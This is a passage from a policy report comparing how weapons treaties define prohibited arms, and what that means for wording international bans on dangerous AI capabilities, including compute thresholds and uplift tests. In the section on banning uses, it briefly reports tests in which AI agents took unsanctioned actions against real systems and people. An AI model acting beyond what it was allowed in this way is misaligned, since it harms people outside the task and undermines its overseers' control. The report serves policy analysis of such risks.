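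The drafters had recent evidence against setting a maximum failure rate instead. In 2006 Israel fired M85 submunitions, which have a self-destruct device, into southern Lebanon. Their makers had advertised a failure rate of around one per cent, but ground surveys estimated it at closer to ten. The failure rate depends on how soft the soil is, the vegetation and the age of the fuse, so a rate measured on a test range is a poor guide to the rate on a battlefield. By contrast, anyone with a specimen can count its submunitions and weigh them.

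Several members kept weapons that meet all five conditions. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, carries two submunitions that descend by parachute and scan the ground for armoured vehicles. The American CBU-105 bomb also searches for vehicles and has self-destruct devices, but it releases 40 warheads, so the treaty bans it for members. The strict numerical limit may unfairly ban a weapon that turns out to be reliable, but it prevents manufacturers from winning an exemption by argument.

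The drafters still assumed that the five features would prevent the harm. A shell that has them is legal even if its electronics fail more often than expected. The drafters could assume this with some confidence because they had decades of experience with duds and could examine weapons already on sale. An AI rule that exempted systems with listed safeguards would need similar evidence that the safeguards work, including against people who try to remove them.

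### Weather and a threshold of harm

Between 1967 and 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos to South Vietnam, to lengthen the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. After the programme became public, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty and in 1975 presented identical drafts of it. The treaty, known as ENMOD (short for environmental modification), opened for signature in 1977.

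ENMOD forbids military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as the means of destroying, damaging or injuring another member state. These techniques change the Earth or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The convention does not restrict peaceful uses, so a government may seed clouds to fill a reservoir or break up a hailstorm. Research and development are also legal.

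The negotiators defined the terms of the threshold in a separate set of understandings. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. Any one of the three is enough. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions adopted in the same year joins similar words with "and", so an attacker breaks that rule only if the damage to the environment meets all three conditions.

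ENMOD might not have covered the operation that inspired it. More than 2,600 flights seeded clouds over a large area for several years, which suggests widespread effects, but the aim was to slow down trucks, and a lawyer could argue that muddying roads causes neither destruction nor injury. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 1974 that the results were limited and unverifiable. If the army that seeded the clouds could not tell how much of the rain was natural, an accuser would have found it even harder to show that the seeding had caused it.

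Mexico objected during the negotiations that a threshold would seem to permit hostile weather-making below it, and the text can fairly be read that way. An army could also carry out several small operations and argue that each stayed under the limit. The convention leaves other gaps because it requires the victim to be another member. When Iraq drained most of its southern marshes in the early 1990s, the damage covered thousands of square kilometres and lasted for years, but it fell mainly on Iraqis, and Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention.

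A member that suspects a breach can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members have vetoes. No publicly known case has tested this procedure. Members may have complied, but the lack of cases is weak evidence of that, because few armies have found a way to control the weather well enough to want it as a weapon. A threshold of harm has another drawback for technologies that can do great damage quickly, including AI systems, because nobody can prove that an act crossed the threshold until the harm has happened or is clearly about to happen.

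### What the narrow wording bought

| Test | What proves a breach | Typical way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration: the projectile's sole object | A shell with no function except spreading gas | Add a second function, or release the gas from a cylinder |
| Incendiary protocol: what the munition is primarily designed to do | Design records and manuals that show burning is the main purpose, plus a forbidden use | Classify the munition as a smoke or lighting device |
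| Cluster munitions convention: physical features | A specimen that lacks one of the five features | Build in the features, whether or not they work well in battle |
| ENMOD: the scale, duration or severity of harm | Deliberate manipulation of nature that harmed another member above the threshold | Stay below the threshold, or blame the weather |

The cluster munitions definition has held up best so far. It is younger than the others, but an inspector can apply it without asking what anyone intended, and a new guidance system doesn't by itself make it obsolete. The gas declaration held up worst, because it covered only projectiles, and only those with no purpose besides spreading gas. "Primarily designed" still works for napalm, which has an obvious main purpose, but works badly for white phosphorus, whose smoke and fire come from the same reaction. ENMOD's definition of a technique has not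 gone out of date, because it is broad enough to cover methods nobody had imagined in 1977, but the treaty's threshold of harm remains untested.

A serious defence of narrow wording is that the states with the weapons would otherwise have refused to sign. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, who want a complete ban on incendiary weapons, acknowledge that the Cold War made one impossible in 1980 and that its supporters settled for less. Those supporters got a rule against firebombing targets among civilians, which had 117 parties by August 2026. ENMOD's threshold and its protection for peaceful uses likewise helped both superpowers accept limits on a technique that one of them had just used. A clear and narrow ban is also one of Crootof's conditions for success.

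A ban can be narrow but unclear, though, like the incendiary protocol, or broad but fairly clear, like the cluster munitions ban. The drafters of the cluster munitions ban negotiated outside the CCW, so no single government could block them, but because the ban was broader, several of the largest producers did not join. In 2011 the United States and others tried to bring those producers into a weaker CCW protocol, which would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones with as little as one safeguard. About 50 states rejected it, mostly because they feared it would give new legitimacy to weapons that the 2008 convention had outlawed.

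So the defence is convincing about how a treaty begins, but less so about what happens afterwards. Supporters of the incendiary protocol hoped in 1980 to strengthen it later, but the consensus rule that protected reluctant states during the negotiations has let a few of them block even a discussion of white phosphorus. Drafters who accept narrow wording to win a signature should settle at the same time how members can widen it, preferably by a vote that no single state can veto.

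## Defining a prohibited AI capability

People who want to ban dangerous AI capabilities mostly agree on the subjects a ban should cover, but they have barely started on the wording. They also have no physical object to describe, as the drafters of older weapons treaties did with shells and lasers.

### What the red lines campaign proposes

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on international red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

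The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI "uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their call contains no specific prohibition. They offer examples separately, without endorsing any of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording. They report that participants in six workshops in five countries independently raised the same six domains: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. People who attend such workshops probably worry about these risks already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments would accept.

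One of the examples would prohibit "the deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". It sets no minimum for "facilitate", so read literally, it covers any model that explains microbiology well. Another would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, including agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Comparing those speeds at least measures something important, but an illegal agent could become legal just because software companies began repairing flaws faster.

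"Behaviour" is also ambiguous. The campaign uses it to mean what a system *can* do, while the World Economic Forum (2025) uses it to mean what a system does, such as breaking into computers. A model that can break into computers but refuses every request to do so would violate a ban on the capability but comply with a ban on the act, at least until somebody found a way around the refusals.

Governments have so far taken up the idea without working out the details. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, but they did not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among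 the signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That timetable runs well past the campaign's deadline.

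### What existing law forbids

Negotiators would find little national law to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, bills, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, India and Brazil. It identifies 127 prohibitions that concern general-purpose AI. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of intent. About half of the use bans are binding law, but only a fifth of the capability bans are. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, where nearly all the rules are non-binding.

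Only one of the 127 prohibitions deals with CBRN weapons, none deals with offensive cyber capability, and none sets a threshold at which a capability becomes illegal. Jurisdictions that address the same risk also describe it differently. On loss of control, Emirati ethics guidelines rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, the Australian state of New South Wales asks for a real-time kill switch and limits on self-replication, and India asks that a human approve critical actions.

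Schwab and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the laws legislators already had. Prohibitions are most common where legislators could extend criminal or online-safety law to AI, and the largest body of binding bans, the European Union's list of prohibited practices, falls mostly outside the campaign's six domains. But their counting method makes the gap look wider than it is, because they included only rules aimed at general-purpose AI and left out defence and national security. They did not count ordinary laws against making biological weapons or breaking into computers. Those laws still apply to someone who does either with an AI model's help, so the main thing missing is a rule for the people who build and release the model.

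Drafters can define a prohibited AI capability in four ways: by use, by designed purpose, by measured capability, or by a *proxy threshold*, a measurable stand-in for the capability. Two cases show how these differ. In the first, a person with little training asks a general-purpose model how to grow a dangerous virus, and a vaccine laboratory asks the same model about the same techniques. In the second, a model searches a program for flaws and writes code that exploits them, which is useful both to the program's maker, who wants to repair the flaws, and to a criminal gang that wants to break in.

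### Banning a use

A ban on uses might read:

> No person shall use an AI system to develop or produce a biological weapon, or to enter a computer without its owner's permission.

This clause exempts the vaccine laboratory and the software maker, but it wrongly prohibits some security research. A researcher who tests a hospital's equipment without asking permission breaks the rule even if they find a flaw and report it the same day.

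A rule about what people use AI for misses the company that released the model, and it may also miss break-ins that nobody ordered. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The rule fits these events badly because the testers had not used the agents to attack anyone.

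### Banning a designed purpose

The laser protocol suggests a second wording:

> No person shall develop or supply an AI system specifically designed, as its sole function or as one of its functions, to help make biological weapons or to break into computers.

In the virus case, this definition covers a group that fine-tunes a model on the records of an old weapons programme, but it misses the general-purpose model that the untrained person is likely to use. It could also wrongly cover a safety researcher who builds a dangerous version of a model to find out how much harm it could do.

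In the software case, the clause covers far too much. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own networks, and the testers need tools designed to break in. Adding "without the owner's permission" would protect the testers, but then a supplier to criminals could claim to make tools for testers, and examining the software might not disprove the claim.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, try to close the first gap by making either intent or capability sufficient. Under their definition, AI is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer wanted. The harm must be achievable at once or after trivial modification. A model that monitors crops would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining before it could identify military targets. The definition does cover a general-purpose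 model that can guide a novice towards a nerve agent. But Gupta and Reddie also cite autonomous discovery of software flaws as an example of a capability that materially facilitates harm, and a defender's best tool has that capability too. Their definition also needs some way to measure how much a system helps someone cause harm.

### Banning a measured capability

A third kind of clause sets a test:

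> No person shall release an AI system that at least doubles the share of untrained people who complete a standard set of laboratory tasks, or that can take over a standard test network unaided.

The first half is a limit on *uplift*, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. To estimate it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI system. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as the harmful one. If 10 people in 100 succeed without the system and 20 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a doubling. A rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 is also a doubling, but it adds one success per 100 people instead of ten, so the drafters have to choose whether to define the limit as a ratio or a difference.

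In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to the company's GPT-4 model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Later models have helped much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

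Results in the laboratory look quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About four people in the group with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that could have been chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

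A legal limit of two lies inside that range, so the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The models would stay on the market if a regulator had to prove that they exceeded the limit, but would be banned if the developers had to prove that they did not. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". On the present evidence, that rule could keep many useful models off the market. The trial is also dated, because the novices worked in the summer of 2025 and developers have released much stronger models since.

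The words "compared with other available tools" create another problem. Once one dangerous model is freely available, an equally dangerous second model adds no uplift, so a rule with this wording would ban the first and allow the second. Drafters could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI system.

In the virus case, the clause wrongly covers a model that is just a good laboratory tutor, because vaccine technicians also have to grow cells. It fails to cover a model that helps trained biologists a lot but novices little, or one that somebody modifies after the test. Regulators have little practice measuring human uplift. Schwab and colleagues found tests of it in only two documents, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a British description of how the government evaluates models.

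Software attacks are easier to measure, since testers can run a system against an isolated network and count how often it breaks in, without any volunteers. But the score doesn't distinguish attack from defence. Allowing systems to find flaws but not exploit them wouldn't solve this, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and that a repair works. The clause therefore wrongly bans a strong defensive tool. It also misses a system that fails the test when working alone but makes a skilled criminal ten times faster.

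### Banning training above a fixed amount of computation

The fourth kind of clause avoids testing the finished system:

> No person shall train an AI system using more than 10²⁴ operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and FLOP is the usual abbreviation for the total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The proposal aims to prevent *superintelligence* until someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive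 tasks, and they believe it could otherwise lead to human extinction.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They choose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than too low. Some models already in use exceed this limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Existing models would stay in use, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. They also want to stop before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Inspectors can also check a limit on computation, because they can find and monitor the chips that large training runs need.

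A fixed limit gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a level of ability that needs *C* operations today needs *C* ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years. Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times the limit, so an equally able model becomes legal when 3ᵗ = 4. The ban would therefore hold back a model of that ability for log 4 ÷ log 3 years, or about 15 months.

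| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations needed at the start to match a legal run of 10²⁴ | Limit that would keep the ban equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After five years, a legal training run would achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. That is more than twice the 10²⁶ threshold that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used to identify models that might threaten national security. To keep the ban equally strict, states would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level where the draft requires any approval.

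Progress may not be so smooth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore let states change the limits later and restrict research into more efficient training. If researchers complied, the yearly gains should shrink and the table would be too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful. The restriction makes the agreement much more intrusive than a numerical limit alone would be, because states would have to supervise what thousands of scientists work on.

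If used as a rule against helping to make biological weapons, the clause would wrongly cover any large new model, including one whose developer has removed the dangerous knowledge. It would not cover small models trained on biological data or models already in circulation. In the software case, it would stop a company from training a better tool for fixing flaws but leave criminals free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues did not write the limit for these cases, although they expect a halt to reduce misuse as well.

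Gupta and Reddie think computation is generally a poor guide to danger. Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples are a strong objection to using computation as a proxy for a specific weapon. They are a weaker objection to Scher and colleagues, who worry about general ability, which has so far grown with the scale of training.

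Proxies also have a political weakness, according to Gupta and Reddie. In January 2025 the US government tied the export of advanced models to the computation used to train them. Within four months it said it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, no one had to show that it had become less likely. A new administration might have withdrawn the rule anyway, but a limit is easier to bargain away when officials haven't written its purpose into the text.

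A compute threshold can work better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and its developer then has to test it. If the presumption is wrong, the developer has run an unnecessary test but still has the model.

### How an export control caught the defenders

States have already tried to define software that breaks into computers. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of sensitive goods and control exports of those goods under their own laws. In 2012 researchers found that someone had sent Bahraini activists FinFisher, a commercial spying program made in Europe. In December 2013 the group, which then had 41 member states, added "intrusion software" to its lists, mainly to control companies that sold such programs to repressive governments.

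The states defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to be able to extract or change data, or to alter a program's normal path of execution so that it followed instructions from outside. The states controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, which includes technical know-how. They did not control the software itself, so the rules did not apply to, for example, a traveller whose phone was infected.

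Security researchers objected that this described their own work. Attackers alter a program's path of execution to take over a computer, but researchers do the same to prove that a flaw is real, and some protective software works in a similar way. The researchers worried most about the control on know-how. A researcher who finds a flaw usually emails the software's maker to explain how to exploit it, and if the maker is abroad, that email could count as an export. Because the arrangement didn't control information that was already public, she could publish the flaw where criminals would see it without a licence, but might need one to warn the company privately.

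The United States proposed its version in May 2015, with a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. Google told the government it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, and nearly all the other public comments were negative too. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew because of the legal uncertainty from a hacking contest in Japan that awarded prizes for revealing flaws in phones. The American government dropped its draft and asked the other states to renegotiate.

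The group agreed on the main exemptions in December 2017. The control on know-how no longer applies to *vulnerability disclosure*, which means identifying a flaw and discussing it with the people responsible for fixing it, or to *cyber incident response*, which means sharing information about an attack with the people dealing with it. Software that only delivers updates with the owner's consent is also exempt. The United States adopted the controls in 2021, with further exceptions of its own.

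The original control had some effect. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spying software to governments, so the company needed separate permission for sales outside Europe. But the drafters had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, and they took four years to exempt the defenders' most ordinary work. Over four years, efficiency gains at the rate Scher and colleagues cite would weaken a limit on computation by a factor of 81.

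The exemptions are also hard to transfer to AI. They leave the technical definition largely unchanged and depend instead on who receives the information and why. A researcher who writes to a software company's security team knows who the recipient is, but an AI model asked for an exploit usually has only the user's text to go on, and a criminal can claim to be on the security team.

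## Permitted purposes in the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties

The chemical and biological weapons treaties go further than the Wassenaar exemptions by making purpose part of the ban itself, so whether a drum of chemicals counts as a weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) instead bans one kind of object, the nuclear explosive, for most of its members and allows them nearly every other use of nuclear energy.

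### Purpose as the definition of a weapon

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes prevent disease, such as making a vaccine. The article does not list specific germs. It also does not mention use in war, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited, but the members declared in 1996 that hostile use effectively violates Article I.

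The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a longer prohibition. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else to do these things. Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their *precursors*, the ingredients that react to form them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. Four groups of purposes are legal:

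- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The *general purpose criterion* bans an agent unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. It applies to a very wide class of substances. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a toxic chemical in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Chlorine and many ordinary medicines meet that definition. The criterion allows a waterworks to keep tonnes of chlorine, but treats the same chlorine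 in a barrel bomb as a chemical weapon.

The criterion also covers agents that nobody has invented yet, because a new poison is illegal from the moment someone makes it as a weapon. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any of the convention's lists of chemicals for inspectors to watch. It was still a chemical weapon, because smearing it on a door handle had no peaceful purpose. The members added Novichok agents to the strictest list in 2019, which gave inspectors more to check but did not change what was legal.

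Both treaties use a design test for delivery equipment. When Switzerland joined the biological convention in 1976, it reserved the right to decide which equipment the ban covered, because hardly any equipment is used only for biological warfare. The United States objected. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the US view as being that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no other use or that they were intended for biological warfare. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria. A crop sprayer, for instance, would be hard to ban on its design alone.

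A ban of this kind requires proof of intent. Some laws state this explicitly. Kiribati's 2006 act, published by PacLII, punishes people who break the chemical ban "intentionally or recklessly". Investigators can still find evidence of intent, and the words "types and quantities" point to the most useful evidence. In 1988 Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the broth in which laboratories raise bacteria. After the Gulf War it told United Nations inspectors that its hospitals needed the medium to diagnose patients, but the inspectors found that the hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk.

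The criterion is only as effective as the national laws that apply it to companies and individuals. The OPCW (2024) reports that by July 2024, 137 members of the chemical convention (71%) had fully defined the permitted purposes in their own law, and 29 had no legislation at all.

The chemical convention doesn't ban an AI model, even one that gives good advice on nerve agents, because a model is not a toxic chemical, a munition or a piece of delivery equipment. The convention does cover anybody who follows that advice to make a weapon. *Double-edged tech*, a brief on AI and dual-use controls from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that even if the OPCW could detect such a capability in a model, it is unclear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first.

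Drafters could borrow the criterion and forbid anyone to hold a model with a dangerous capability except for listed purposes. The wording would not go out of date when a new kind of model appeared. But the reference to "quantities" would hardly help distinguish permitted from prohibited uses. Iraq revealed its biological weapons programme by buying about two hundred times as much culture broth as its hospitals used, whereas a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner each need only one copy of a model. An investigator would need other evidence, such as what the holder asked the model to do.

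### One chemical through the rules

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent known as mustard gas. The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may make in very large amounts, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and which manufacturers now use to make plastics. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) notes that even chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2 can have important scientific and economic uses.

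The treaty text on the OPCW's website lists thiodiglycol as item 13 in part B of Schedule 2. The thresholds below come from the treaty and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025).

| List | Example | Who must declare | When inspectors may come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sulfur mustard | Any facility that makes it, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | At any declared facility |
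| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | A site that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Suppose a British company makes ink for ballpoint pens, which Singapore Customs (2025) lists among the products that may contain Schedule 2 chemicals. If the company mixes 600 kilograms of thiodiglycol into ink in a year, it reports only basic quantities, which the government adds to a national total. At 4 tonnes it must file a declaration for the site, stating the purpose, the amounts bought, used and sold, the countries it traded with, and its British suppliers and customers. It is a crime to fail to file without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. If its use grows to 12 tonnes, OPCW inspectors may visit.

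A second company that buys the finished ink to fill pens probably doesn't have to declare anything, because the British rules exempt mixtures containing 30% thiodiglycol or less. Concentration also matters in international trade. Members may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the convention, but an American regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile exempts mixtures with no more than 10% by weight of a chemical like thiodiglycol, as well as consumer goods packaged for retail sale, such as a box of pens. The rules for Schedule 3 chemicals are looser, and a member may export them to an outside state if it makes sure that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes, according to Acts Online's *Transfers to States not party to this Convention*.

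If the ink company turned its thiodiglycol into sulfur mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, much tighter limits would apply. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, not industrial ones. The drafters allowed medical use since one of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1 is a cancer drug. Members must also notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but they later waived the wait for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

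The thresholds determine who has to report and who may be inspected, not what is legal. Someone who keeps 50 kilograms of thiodiglycol in a garage to make mustard gas is below every threshold but already has a chemical weapon. Under the treaty, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The trade in thiodiglycol also shows how a court can establish intent. In the 1980s a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of the chemical. Iraq used it to make mustard gas, which it used against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers. Van Anraat claimed he thought the chemical was for the textile industry. In 2005 a court in The Hague rejected this claim and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew what Saddam Hussein intended for the Kurds.

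AI law could copy this division between a permanent ban and a list that members can update. A computation threshold that triggers testing, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, already works much like a schedule, and regulators could change the number without rewriting the ban. Declaring an AI model differs from declaring a chemical because a company can give a model to someone else and still have it. A chemical company uses up or ships what it declares, so the amounts it buys, uses and sells should add up.

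### Tear gas, policing and war

Governments exempted some police use of toxic chemicals from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, as well as industrial use. Police may fire tear gas at a crowd, but Article I forbids members to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". A riot-control agent is a chemical not listed in the treaty's schedules that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. According to the OPCW, members must declare which types they hold.

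One reason to let a government use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy soldiers is that a soldier who sees a cloud coming can't tell whether it is tear gas or something worse, and his army may retaliate with something worse. Another is that tear gas in battle often helps to kill. American forces in Vietnam used it to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels into the open, where other weapons could reach them. Police who use it to clear a street usually don't create either problem.

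The convention doesn't define "method of warfare", and the United States still allows some uses of riot-control agents in war. A 1975 order by President Gerald Ford lets American forces use them for defensive purposes that save lives, such as rescuing the crew of a downed aircraft or controlling rioting prisoners. When the Senate consented to the convention in 1997, it required the president to leave that order in place.

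The words "law enforcement including domestic riot control" raise a more serious doubt about which chemicals the police may use, and on whom. "Including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and it has to, if only because some member states execute prisoners by lethal injection.

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the fourth day Russian forces pumped an aerosol through the ventilation system, waited for people to lose consciousness, stormed the building and shot the militants. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the aerosol. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. Ten years later, scientists at Porton Down, Britain's military research laboratory, reported traces of two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors'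 clothing and in a survivor's urine.

Russia could argue that ending a siege in its own capital is law enforcement. But the type and quantity of the chemical must still fit that purpose. An aerosol gives a small child near a vent and a large man at the back very different doses, and with these drugs the dose that knocks someone out can be close to the one that stops their breathing. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling under human rights law, accepted the decision to use gas because of the threat to the hostages, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly.

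The chemical convention does not specifically mention drugs that act on the central nervous system. In December 2021 its members partly closed this gap when they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia was one of the 10 that voted against.

The members could do this because the convention allows a two-thirds majority to decide when consensus fails. Russia alone could have stopped the decision under the consensus rule that has blocked talks on white phosphorus. But the decision is a shared reading of the treaty, not an amendment, and states that voted against it may not accept it. It also covers only aerosols, and not, for example, drugs fired in darts.

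The war in Ukraine is the largest current test of the rule on warfare. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as a method of warfare. That November the OPCW reported that samples from a trench near the village of Illinka, including a grenade, contained the tear gas CS. In February and June 2025 it reported finding CS in samples from other incidents. The OPCW did not assign blame in any of the three reports, because Ukraine had asked for technical help and the experts had no mandate to do so. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemicals had become widespread and included chloropicrin. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

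The law is clearer than the question of blame. Using CS tear gas on a front line between two armies is hard to describe as policing. Chloropicrin, which farmers use to fumigate soil, is listed in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it can't be a riot-control agent under the treaty. But the policing exception makes violations easier, because armies and interior ministries can lawfully own tear-gas grenades, and a soldier can carry one to the front.

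### Research on defence against germs

The biological convention permits "protective" work, and protecting people against a disease often requires handling the agent that causes it. Researchers may grow a virus to test a vaccine, or turn bacteria into an aerosol to test a mask or detector. Someone developing a weapon would do several of the same things. After joining the treaty, the Soviet Union used this overlap to hide a very large weapons programme behind civilian research.

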